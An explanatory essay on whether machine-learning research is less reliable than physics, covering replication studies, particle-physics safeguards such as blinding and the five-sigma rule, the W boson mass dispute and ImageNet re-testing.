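# Is the machine-learning literature less reliable than physics?

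## What "reliable" means and what the question asks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of its papers report experiments. Researchers build a model, measure how well it performs, and claim that it does better than earlier ones. Physics is older and much less uniform. A particle physicist may share a detector with three thousand colleagues, while a condensed matter physicist, who studies solids and liquids, may work with four people on a crystal that only one laboratory can grow.

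Researchers disagree about which literature deserves more trust. Critics of machine learning say it falls short of the standards of physics. Its defenders answer that the code is open and that other people quickly use any useful result, so mistakes are discovered. Some physicists think their own field has a replication problem.

People often ask together whether machine learning is less reliable than physics and whether the "replication crisis" has made it even less reliable. This involves at least three questions: how reliable machine learning is now, how that compares with physics, and whether it has got worse. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. For example, machine learning could be less reliable than particle physics but improving, or as reliable as condensed matter physics but declining.

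The reliability of a literature is the share of its main claims that would hold up if somebody checked them carefully or tested them on new data. Researchers estimate this share by repeating the studies in a sample of papers, and the estimate depends heavily on their method.

Calling a literature "degraded" implies that it was once better. That claim needs evidence, ideally from the same test applied to papers from two periods. Failed replications don't provide it, because a paper that fails a test in 2015 was just as weak when it was published. Methodologists had been pointing out since 1962 that most psychology studies were too small to detect the effects they were looking for, some fifty years before people began to speak of a crisis.

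### Reproducing a result and replicating it

Different sciences have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways, so *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a National Academies report that the US Congress requested in 2017, defines both. In the report, reproducibility means getting consistent computational results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. The report uses a third term, generalizability, for how far a result holds in other settings or populations.

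A reproduction should often match the original result almost bit for bit. Replication has no such standard because new data bring new chance variation, and the committee thought it might be best to judge a replication by how closely it agrees with the original instead of as a pass or a fail.

Physics has good examples of both reproduction and replication. LIGO, the US observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, put its recordings of the signal online. Outside physicists reproduced the result by analysing those recordings again and recovering the signal. The discovery of the Higgs boson is an example of replication. In 2012, two teams at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, each with its own detector and its own collisions, found a new particle with a mass near 125 gigaelectronvolts, about 133 times that of a proton. Physicists who reported on replication in condensed matter research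 have since used the same definitions.

Machine-learning authors use these words more loosely. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers since 2017 that presented themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them into eight topics. Only 16.8% dealt mainly with whether a different team can get the results from the original code and data, and another 15.8% with whether a different team can get them with its own code or data. The largest group, 19.8%, was about how to decide which of two models is better. Others studied researchers' incentives, errors in the labelling of data, or whether old software still runs. So a machine-learning researcher who complains of a reproducibility crisis may mean that the code crashes, or that it runs but compares models unfairly.

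Reproducing a machine-learning result means downloading a paper's code and data, running the program and checking whether it gives the published score. Replication takes more work. Edward Raff, the first author of that review, had earlier tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers by writing his own code, with mixed success. Other researchers tried to repeat studies that predict which hospital patients will die, but the published descriptions lacked the detail needed to assemble comparable patient data.

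Raff's exercise does not fit neatly into the National Academies' scheme, since someone who writes new code may still use the old data. Raff and colleagues call it replication, following the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. That seems right for a field whose apparatus is code, because writing new code is much like building a second instrument in physics. It makes sense to count a study as a replication if it either collects new data or rebuilds the experiment independently.

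### A small machine-learning experiment

Suppose a group wants a program that can tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. It collects 10,000 pictures, labels each one, and sets 2,000 aside as a test set. During training, the program works through the other 8,000, guessing what each picture shows, comparing its guess with the label, and adjusting its internal numbers a little. It repeats this many thousands of times. The group needs the test set because a program that had merely memorised its training pictures would get all of them right and might still be useless on a new one.

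Suppose the finished model labels 1,880 of the 2,000 test pictures correctly, a score of 94%. That score means little without others to compare it with. If other groups train and test on the same pictures, divided in the same way, the collection becomes a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers can compare models. The group will also want a baseline, the existing method it hopes to beat. If the baseline gets 1,864 pictures right, or 93.2%, the paper's claim to progress depends on a difference of 16 pictures.

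The score also depends on chance, because the program usually starts from random internal numbers and sees the pictures in random order. The computer generates this randomness from a single starting number, the random seed. With another seed, the same method might score 93.2% or 94.8%, and the advantage of 16 photographs would vanish or double. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues replicated results in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, and found that the choice of seed and the scale of the rewards significantly changed how large the improvements looked.

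Anyone with the group's code, pictures and seed should get 94% again, or very close to it, since different hardware can round numbers differently. But suppose the group photographed all its dogs on grass and all its cats indoors. The model may have learned to recognise grass. If so, the claim that it can tell cats from dogs is false, even though every rerun will still give about 94% and new photographs taken in the same places may too.

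### Where the phrase "replication crisis" comes from

The phrase dates from the early 2010s. The psychologist Daryl Bem had published experiments that used methods common in his field and seemed to show extrasensory perception, but other psychologists could not replicate the results. Direct replications also failed for a well-known experiment in which words about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly. By November 2012 the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* had a special section on the subject, with one article asking whether the "replicability crisis" was overblown. The section's editors, Hal Pashler and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, wrote that psychologists had become "the public face for the replicability problems of science", and Nature's *Psychologists do some soul-searching* (2012) reported the remark.

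The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had similar trouble repeating promising laboratory findings in cancer and related fields. Bayer succeeded with 25% of those it tried, and Amgen with 11%. These rates became famous, though neither company disclosed enough about the experiments for anyone else to judge the results.

Larger and more open projects followed. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. This was replication in the National Academies' terms, although the title uses the word "reproducibility". Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. In psychology, a significant result is normally one that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. The average effect fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

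In cancer biology, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. They counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three of five criteria. By that rule, 40% of the positive findings replicated, as did 46% of all findings, including those where the original had found no effect. The median positive effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. They had planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to work out effect sizes and plan the repeats were publicly accessible for just four of the 193.

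The biggest effort so far, a programme called SCORE, appeared in Nature in April 2026. Its 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested claims from 164 papers on new evidence, and 49% of the papers held up. They found no significant trend by year of publication. Claims of "degradation" need this kind of evidence, though this study covers only ten years.

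A companion study, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested whether published numbers follow from the original data. Only 24% of the 600 papers in its random sample had available data. The researchers could check 143 papers, and they reproduced the results exactly for 54% of these and at least approximately for 74%.

In the same issue of Nature, the Institute for Replication published *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). Its teams checked 110 recent papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, and could reproduce more than 85% of the claims. They then varied the analysis in ways that seemed reasonable, such as dropping outliers or adding control variables, while mostly keeping the same data. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant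 and in the same direction. Code that reproduces a paper's results can still contain mistakes. An earlier version of this work, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), reported coding errors in about a quarter of the studies.

### Why these rates do not line up

With so many percentages to hand it is tempting to rank the sciences by them. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

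| Project | What the teams repeated | How papers got in | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies, with new data | From three journals | Significant result | 36% |
| Errington and colleagues | 50 cancer biology experiments | High-impact papers, where a repeat proved feasible | At least three of five criteria | 46% of effects |
| Tyner and colleagues | Claims from 164 social science papers, on new evidence | Random draw, then feasibility | Significant result with the same pattern | 49% |
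| Miske and colleagues | The original analysis of 143 social science papers | Random draw, then availability of data | Within 15% of the published values (within 0.05 for p-values) | 74% |
| *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* | The original analysis of 110 papers | Mostly the teams' own choice, from journals that require shared data | Published results come out again | Over 85% |

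The two highest rates come from running old analyses on old data, which is an easier test than gathering new evidence. Tests that use new data also differ from one another. Among the 24 economics papers in the SCORE replications, 42.5% held up. When the Institute for Replication's teams added new data to the papers they were checking, such as a later wave of the same survey, 87% of the significant estimates survived, in a sample made up mostly of economics. The difference is not good evidence that economics became more reliable, because SCORE set up fresh tests of old claims, while the Institute's teams extended the datasets of papers that most teams had picked for themselves.

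Selection can change a rate just as much. The Institute's study describes its sample as a possible "optimistic upper bound", because the journals involved enforce data sharing. The SCORE figures support this. Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026) reports that the rate of approximate reproduction rose from 74% to 91% where the original authors had shared both data and code. Dividing the 105 papers that were reproduced at least approximately by all 600 in the sample would give a stricter rate of 17.5%. That would be too harsh, since many of the other papers might be sound, but it is defensible as a measure of how many results have been confirmed.

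The measured rate of robustness also depends on who does the checking. In the Institute's project, more experienced teams found lower rates, which suggests that a more experienced group overall would have found less than 72%.

The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. The psychology project's 36% becomes 39% if the replicators judge success themselves, and 47% if the test is whether the original effect lies within the replication's margin of error. The New York Times (2026) reports 39%, so both 36% and 39% are now quoted as the project's headline rate. The spread was wider in cancer biology. Of the positive effects with numerical results, 79% went in the same direction as before, 43% were also significant, and 3% were at least as large as the original. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to their replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

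The mismatch is worse between machine learning and physics. A machine-learning researcher with enough computing power can often rerun someone else's experiment in a day, and will tend to pick one whose code is online. Particle physicists can't rerun ten years of collisions that way, so they compare results from two detectors or measure the same quantity by another method, and they rarely express the outcome as a percentage of papers.

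## The case that machine learning falls short of physics

Nobody has tested the reliability of both fields in the same way, so people who consider machine learning less reliable argue mainly from how researchers work. They say that physicists have had a long time to learn how they fool themselves and have built defences against it, while machine learning is younger, more crowded and faster-moving, and has few such defences.

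People who consider machine learning less reliable than physics often cite a figure of 70%. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, discusses it in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, an essay for the OECD. He reports that John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who has spent much of his career on errors in research, suggested that this share of AI research was irreproducible and pointed to the field's immaturity compared with sciences such as physics. Gundersen adds that physics has the lowest rate of false findings, and that AI researchers could aim to match it.

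The 70% figure is best read as an informed outsider's guess, because very little evidence supports it. Gundersen cites Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which he dates to 2022 but which PLOS Medicine published in 2005. The paper makes a mathematical argument about research in general, and most of its examples come from medicine. Ioannidis did not repeat a sample of AI experiments for it, and Gundersen cites no count of failures from another source and no rate for physics.

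Gundersen has firmer evidence that the field is immature. He and Sigbjørn Kjensmo read 400 papers from two leading AI conferences and found that only 6% stated their research question and 5% their hypothesis. The missing hypotheses matter less than they seem to, because so many of these papers test the same one, that the new method beats the old. In a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Gundersen also argues that Ioannidis's reasons for expecting false findings apply to AI. Effects are small, since a new method may beat the old one by only 0.5 to 1.5%. Researchers can vary their designs and analyses almost without limit, and they hurry to publish the most impressive result because the field is so fashionable. These are good reasons to expect errors, but we can't tell from them how many there are.

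In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, told the audience at NIPS, the field's main conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize for a paper that had held up well over ten years. Alchemists did useful things, he said, such as improving glass and dyes, but they also thought they could turn other metals into gold. He worried that researchers were building systems for health care and other serious uses with tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected that engineers usually build things before they understand them, as they did with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics.

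LeCun's answer is fair as far as reliability goes, because a method can work every time without anyone knowing why. But not understanding a method does indirect harm, since a researcher who has no theory of what score to expect will find it hard to notice one that is too good to be true.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, placed seven fields on a chart by how much each publishes and how reproducible its findings are, with "alchemy" at the low end of reproducibility and "science" at the high end. Computer science scored low, while the physical sciences scored highest, with mathematics close behind.

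Information and computer science produced 818,642 publications in 2024, 72% more than in 2019, while the physical sciences produced 318,808, up 12%. These figures are counts, but the reproducibility scores are the two authors' own judgement, and they call their charts "entirely indicative". They marked computer science down because other researchers had failed to repeat published work or run published code. One of the studies they relied on tested how well AI agents and doctoral students could reproduce recent papers, so its low scores may reflect the skill of those agents and students. The authors marked physics up because much of it is theory and because particle physicists set a strict standard for discoveries, but they cite no attempt to reproduce a sample of physics papers.

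They judged computer science by its track record but physics by its rules, and they used particle physics to represent all of physics, including condensed matter, where some prominent results have failed. An argument based on rules can still be good if the rules work.

### What particle physicists do before they publish

Thomas Junk of Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, and Louis Lyons of Imperial College London and Oxford describe the rules in detail in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2021). In a typical search, an accelerator smashes particles together and a detector records the debris. A new particle would show up as extra collisions at a certain mass, which form a bump on an otherwise smooth curve. The smooth part is the background, which known physics produces. A bump can also come from chance, a badly calibrated detector,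 or a physicist who keeps adjusting the selection of collisions until a bump appears.

Before collecting any data, a physics team calculates the expected sensitivity of its experiment, for instance how significant a signal it would probably see if the particle it is looking for were real. Funding agencies insist on this because the experiments cost so much. The team repeats the calculation when it knows its detector better, but still before it looks at the result. If the outcome fits none of the hypotheses, the team has good reason to suspect a mistake. If the team finds nothing, readers can use the calculation to judge whether the experiment would have detected the particle if it existed.

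Next, physicists have to convert signals from millions of detector elements into energies and directions. Large collaborations give this job to separate calibration groups, whose numbers everyone uses. A team that hopes for a discovery therefore can't shift the energy scale in its favor, even unintentionally.

Physicists also test an analysis on data where they already know the answer. A control sample is a set of collisions in which the signal should be absent or very weak, so anything that shows up there comes from the background or a mistake. The reverse check uses a "standard candle", a familiar signal that the analysis ought to find.

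The CMS Collaboration (2024) did a check of this kind in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*. CMS is one of the large detectors at CERN, and the W boson is a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. It can decay into a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and a neutrino, which escapes unseen, so the physicists had to infer the W's mass from the muon alone. They tested their method on the Z boson, which can decay into two visible muons and whose mass earlier experiments had measured very precisely. They treated one of the muons as if it were an invisible neutrino and got a mass 6 million electronvolts (MeV) below the accepted value of about 91,188 MeV, with an uncertainty of 14 MeV.

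In a blind analysis, the team fixes every step before it sees the result. It can develop the analysis on simulated collisions, or on real ones from outside the region where the signal would be. For a measurement, the software can add a secret number to the result. CMS used a random offset of up to 500 MeV in either direction, about fifty times its final uncertainty, and removed it only after the team had settled all its procedures. If reviewers learn that a team tuned its selection to enlarge a signal, the team has to discard the data it used for tuning and find more.

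Internal review comes next. Junk and Lyons describe how it worked at CDF, a detector at Fermilab. A working group of specialists heard each analysis, asked questions, and approved it only after getting satisfactory answers. A committee of colleagues who had not worked on the analysis then reviewed the draft paper, and after that the whole collaboration could comment in two rounds. The process could take months or even years. Members who still disagreed could take their names off the paper. Finally, the paper went to the journal's referees, who often belonged to a rival collaboration.

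To claim a discovery, a team must also satisfy the five-sigma rule. Sigma is the standard deviation, the usual measure of random scatter, and chance alone would push a result five sigma above expectation about once in 3.5 million tries (a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷). Psychologists normally use a threshold of 0.05. Physicists adopted such a strict rule partly because many three- and four-sigma effects had faded when more data came in. They can still publish a three-sigma result, but they call it "evidence".

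Physicists also correct for the number of places they looked. Suppose a team scans 100 separate masses for a bump. At any one mass, chance produces a three-sigma bump about once in 740 tries. The probability of at least one in the whole scan is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so such a bump is weak evidence. For a five-sigma bump, the probability is still only about 1 in 35,000. The correction is harder to make when the choices are less visible. Junk and Lyons give the example of a collaboration that has several teams analyse the same collisions with different machine-learning methods, then publishes the strongest result. They recommend choosing the analysis with the best expected sensitivity, without looking at the results.

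Particle physicists also publish searches that find nothing. Null results from CERN's Large Hadron Collider have excluded so many speculative ideas that one nickname for it is the "theory assassin". CMS Collaboration's *In search of unknown forces* describes a typical search. The team looked for abnormal interactions between W and Z bosons, saw only what standard theory predicts, and used the result to set the tightest limits so far on how strong such interactions could be.

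Machine-learning researchers do some of this. Keeping a test set out of training, for instance, is a mild form of blinding. But usually the same few people invent the method, tune the baseline, run the test and choose which runs to report, and nothing stops them from adjusting the model after seeing the test score. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their predictions and planned experiments in advance, and that AI researchers seldom publish negative results.

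### What a stricter threshold achieves

Ioannidis's 2005 essay contains a simple formula for the share of positive findings that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (1 − b)R / ((1 − b)R + a)

Here R is the prior odds, the number of true ideas for every false one among the ideas researchers test. The power, 1 − b, is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect. The threshold, a, is the chance that a false idea passes the test by luck.

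Suppose researchers test 1,100 ideas, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so R is 0.1. With a power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, they detect 80 of the true ideas and get 50 false positives, so 62% of their 130 positive findings are true. If they switch to the five-sigma threshold and keep the same power, the expected number of false positives drops from 50 to 0.0003, and over 99.99% of the positive findings are true.

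Particle physicists often test ideas that are much less likely to be true. Suppose R is 0.0001, or one true idea for every 10,000 false ones. At the 0.05 threshold, researchers who test 10,001 such ideas can expect 500 false positives and 0.8 true positives, so only about 0.16% of their findings are true. At five sigma, 99.6% are true. A field that tests mostly speculative ideas therefore can't rely on the 0.05 threshold, even if its researchers are honest.

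To keep the power at 0.8, an experiment with the stricter threshold needs about five and a half times as much data as one with a one-sided threshold of 0.05.

The formula can also produce almost any error rate, depending on R. With a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, the share of false findings is 70% if R is about 0.027, or one good idea for every 37 bad ones. But nobody has measured R for machine learning. R may be fairly high for much of the field's routine work, since it isn't very surprising that a small change to a model helps a little on one benchmark.

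A more serious problem is that the threshold accounts only for luck, so the formula in this form assumes no systematic error, the kind that pushes every measurement the same way. Suppose an unnoticed mistake creates a signal in one of every hundred tests of a false idea. False ideas then pass at a rate of roughly a + 0.01, and no threshold can remove the 0.01. The last column of the table shows the effect of this error.

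| Prior odds R | True findings at a = 0.05 | True findings at five sigma | True findings at five sigma, with a 1% rate of unnoticed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | Over 99.99% | 89% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 99.6% | 0.8% |

For unlikely hypotheses, a 1% rate of unnoticed mistakes cancels nearly all the reliability gained from the five-sigma rule. The fuller formula in Ioannidis's essay, which includes a term for bias, gives much the same answer here. Junk and Lyons also acknowledge this limit, explaining that the rule makes chance an implausible explanation and so leaves physicists free to argue about systematic errors. The same limit applies in machine learning, where a model that has learned to recognise grass instead of dogs could easily pass a five-sigma test.

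### False results that got through

If the safeguards work, particle physics should have few false results, and most of those should come from experiments that skipped a safeguard. Some of the field's history matches this prediction.

In 1981 a group at Stanford reported signs of free quarks. Quarks are the constituents of protons and neutrons, and they carry one third or two thirds of an electron's charge. Earlier searches for single quarks had almost all failed. The Stanford group levitated small niobium balls and worked out the charge on each from how it moved in an oscillating electric field. Of 39 measurements, 14 gave the fractional charge of a quark. But the group had chosen which runs to keep and which corrections to apply while it could see how each choice affected the charge. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to every charge and subtract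 it only after the group had made its decisions. The group published no further results from the experiment.

The pentaquark story is more worrying, because other experiments at first confirmed the claim. In 2003 four experiments found signs, at four to five sigma, of a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark, the Θ⁺, with a mass of about 1.54 gigaelectronvolts. Six more experiments reported evidence for it over the next couple of years, and some of the physicists won national prizes. But the particle does not exist. Larger experiments later found no sign of it, and in at least one case the signal disappeared when physicists continued an original experiment with the same reaction and beam energy but far more collisions.

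Chance alone can hardly explain ten positive results. Junk and Lyons suspect several causes, including poor estimates of the background and data selection without blinding. After the first reports, everyone knew which mass to look at, and a team that wasn't working blind could adjust its selection until a signal appeared there. Physicists at CERN did find pentaquarks in 2015, but these are much heavier and contain a different mix of quarks.

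A milder version of this problem occurs in ordinary measurements. When physicists plotted successive measurements of the same quantities by date, they found that new values tended to be close to earlier ones. This comes partly from systematic errors that the experiments shared. It may also come from experimenters who search hard for mistakes when their result disagrees with the accepted value and stop searching when it agrees.

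The mass of the W boson is a harder case for the critics than free quarks or the Θ⁺, because the teams that measured it used the modern safeguards. The other two cases might seem to support more blinding, and so the critics' view.

The standard model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts the W boson's mass from other measured quantities, and the latest prediction is 80,357 ± 6 MeV. The CDF collaboration reported 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CDF II detector* (2022). This was more precise than all earlier measurements combined, and about seven standard deviations from the prediction. If CDF was right, unknown particles were probably affecting the W. CMS later measured 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the standard model.

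The CDF and CMS values are 73.3 MeV apart. If their uncertainties are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or 13.7 MeV, and the gap is 5.4 standard errors. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. The calculation is approximate because both teams depend on models of how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks, and some errors in those models would affect both results.

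A working group of physicists from the rival experiments has done the comparison more carefully. Before CMS had a result, *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (Amoroso, Andari and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the existing values to a common theoretical basis and found CDF 3.6 standard deviations from the average of the others. *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026) reports the group's May 2026 update, in which the compatibility probability is 0.06% for all the measurements together and 96.9% without CDF. The official world average, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, now excludes CDF.

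Both teams had used random offsets to hide their results and had checked their methods on the Z boson. Larger samples won't settle the matter either, because statistical scatter accounts for only 2.4 MeV of CMS's uncertainty and 6.4 MeV of CDF's, far too little to explain the 73 MeV gap between their results.

Physicists have looked for the mistake without finding it. Early critics suspected the theoretical calculations behind CDF's analysis, but *ResBos2 and the CDF W Mass Measurement* (2022) tested two of the main criticisms and found that neither could explain the deviation. *Status of the W boson mass and the future of the electroweak* (2025) reports that CDF's 2022 value and its previous one, which used a quarter of the same data, are compatible with a probability of only a few percent, mainly because of the decays into muons. The review suggests that only new measurements or an independent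 reanalysis of CDF's data might resolve this.

David Toback, CDF's spokesperson, said in CERN Courier's *W mass snaps back* (2024) that the collaboration had no explanation for its disagreement with other measurements. He took the agreement between the CERN experiments seriously but called their results "early days", since CDF had refined its own method over thirty years. New physics is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because D0, another detector at the same Fermilab accelerator, also disagrees with CDF. The CDF value is probably wrong, but that judgement is based on the weight of the other results.

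This is evidence against the idea that blinding and review are enough, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that particle physics is reliable. The disputed amount is less than a tenth of one percent of the W's mass, and physicists know about it because they built several detectors that could measure that mass. They also had a theory that predicted its value. But if CDF's erroneous result had happened to match the prediction, it would have attracted much less scrutiny.

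Physicists have a similar puzzle with the muon. For 25 years, its measured wobble in a magnetic field disagreed slightly with the theoretical prediction, which some took as a hint of new particles. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) reports that newer calculations match the measurement. But the old prediction relied partly on data from other experiments, and physicists now suspect a problem there.

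Junk and Lyons conclude that particle physicists publish reliable results "nearly all of the time". They may be right, but they work in the field and don't count how many results held up. They also cite a study of repeated measurements of particle properties. Many of the values agreed, but a long tail differed by far more than the stated uncertainties allowed.

### Which safeguards machine learning could borrow

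Several of these habits don't require a collaboration of three thousand people or a particle accelerator. A group that builds models can have someone else keep the answers to the test set and score the finished model once, as competitions with hidden test data already do. It can also run control experiments, such as shuffling the labels on its training pictures so that there is nothing left to learn. If the model still beats chance on correctly labelled test pictures, the experiment has a flaw. The group can also report how many versions of the model it tried before it found the one in the paper, much as physicists count the places where they looked for a bump.

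Machine learning could borrow the calculation of expected sensitivity from physics just as easily. The cat-and-dog model scored 94% on 2,000 test pictures, against 93.2% for the baseline. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.77 percentage points, so the improvement is roughly one sigma. For the same improvement to reach five sigma, the group would need about 47,000 test pictures, or perhaps fewer if it compared the two models picture by picture. It could have calculated this before training anything. It would also have to repeat the training with different random seeds, because a larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

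Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out that most AI experiments, unlike those in psychology or medicine, don't have to wait for volunteers, so researchers can often use large samples. That is true of small models, but much less true when a single training run costs millions of dollars.

Five sigma would be a poor threshold for most of machine learning. Junk and Lyons defend it as suited to particle physics, where a discovery can wait for more data because the facts of nature won't change, and where withdrawing a claim embarrasses thousands of people. They don't recommend it for drug trials, where patients can die because of a delay. A false claim about a slightly better image classifier mostly wastes other researchers' time, and a very strict threshold would hide many small but real improvements. A threshold well below five sigma, combined with an honest count of attempts, would probably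 catch most flukes.

Other safeguards require a large collaboration. Five people can't set up a separate calibration group or put a draft through two rounds of comments from a thousand colleagues. Junk and Lyons also note that most members of a big collaboration had no part in any given analysis, so they gain little from an exciting claim and share the embarrassment if it fails. A small machine-learning team lacks this motive for caution because nearly every author wants the method to work.

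Physics' strong theory is even harder for machine learning to copy. The standard model lets particle physicists calculate what they should see if nothing new is there. A machine-learning researcher has to compare a new method with a baseline, and the baseline's score depends on how much effort went into tuning it. This also makes null results less informative. A search at CERN that finds nothing can exclude a published theory over a definite range of masses, whereas a method that fails to improve a model may only have had the wrong settings. Particle physicists also specialize as theorists or experimenters, so experimenters almost never test their own theories, while machine-learning researchers usually test methods they invented themselves.

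Particle physicists also have the advantage that every muon is like every other muon, so they never have to ask whether their sample is representative. No reform could give machine-learning researchers this advantage, because photographs, patients and sentences differ from one collection to the next. A machine-learning result can be correct for one collection and fail on another.

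## The case that open code and constant reuse keep machine learning sound

Defenders of machine learning argue that most of the checking happens after publication. A particle physics collaboration has to review a result for months, because almost nobody outside it could repeat the experiment. A machine-learning team can put its code, data and trained model online, where anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Thousands of people may be running a useful method within weeks, often on problems its inventors never tried. On this view a bad paper does little harm, because researchers trust a method only once it has worked for them and drop it if it is useless, whatever the paper claimed.

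### Frictionless reproducibility

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He credits the rapid progress of AI to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, more than to any single invention such as deep learning. Researchers share their data, along with code that anyone can rerun exactly, and they compete on challenge problems, each with a public dataset, an agreed scoring method and a public leaderboard. The sharing has to be nearly effortless, so that a researcher who hears about a new result can fetch everything with a line of code and repeat the experiment within minutes.

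Donoho thinks a field needs shared data, shared code and a public challenge all at once. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, had shared data and a leaderboard, but entrants mostly kept their code to themselves, so others couldn't build on it. Medical researchers often share a task and their algorithms but can't share patients' records. If researchers share data and code without a challenge, other people can rerun the analysis but have little reason to. A public score gives them a reason, because they want to know how the leader did it.

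He contrasts this with an older standard, under which authors released only some of their code and data and readers had to work out the rest. Readers kept running into undocumented steps, and many became sceptical of any result from another laboratory. Making experiments easy to rerun removes much of that doubt.

Most of Donoho's argument is about speed, though, and a field can move fast while publishing many false claims if its members soon learn which ones to ignore. He also admits that random tweaks can win a close competition by luck, and he relies on the community to examine the winning method afterwards.

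Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *metascience of pull requests* (2025) that significance tests and error bars have been poor guides for machine learning, and that conferences should ask for open code, data and models instead. He endorses a reader's remark that papers have become advertisements for "pull requests", which are proposed changes to shared software that anyone who doubts the paper can try.

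Recht also agrees with the reader that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and the dispute over the W boson's mass supports him. But rerunning the same code on the same data repeats a systematic error, such as that of the model that recognised grass instead of dogs. Reuse protects against such errors only if people try the method on new data.

### New test sets for old models

Particle physicists have to discard data they used for tuning, but machine-learning researchers have often adjusted their models for years to score well on one public test set. In theory, this overfitting to the test set should inflate the scores, much as pupils would improve at an exam that never changed.

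Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this effect in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that had been the field's leading benchmark for almost ten years. They built a new test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time, paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and drew 10,000 images from the results. They built a smaller test set in the same way for another benchmark, CIFAR-10, and then tested a decade's worth of models on both new sets.

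Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
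| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point either way. Overfitting is a poor explanation too. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost the most, and in fact they tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet the relation was roughly

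new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old test would therefore score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 11.1. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, models scored almost the same as on the old test.

This is why the experiment supports trust in rankings more than in scores. Harder photographs lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, so the loss nearly cancels when one model is compared with another. It doesn't cancel in a claim such as "this model is 83% accurate" or "this model beats humans", which depends on the choice of pictures. Most machine-learning papers claim an improvement over a baseline, and the result supports such claims, at least where the improvement is large. It is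 much weaker support for small improvements. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old test, and the two tied on the new one.

The experiment also did not sample the literature as a whole, because Recht and colleagues mostly ran models whose code was already public and widely used. Defenders of the field would expect these models to hold up. For an older technique, Fisher vectors, the researchers found no public code that reached the published accuracy, so they had to write their own. Their version fell 17% short of the published figure on one standard measure.

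Later work extended the finding about rankings to another image collection, ImageNot. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that popular vision models ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet.

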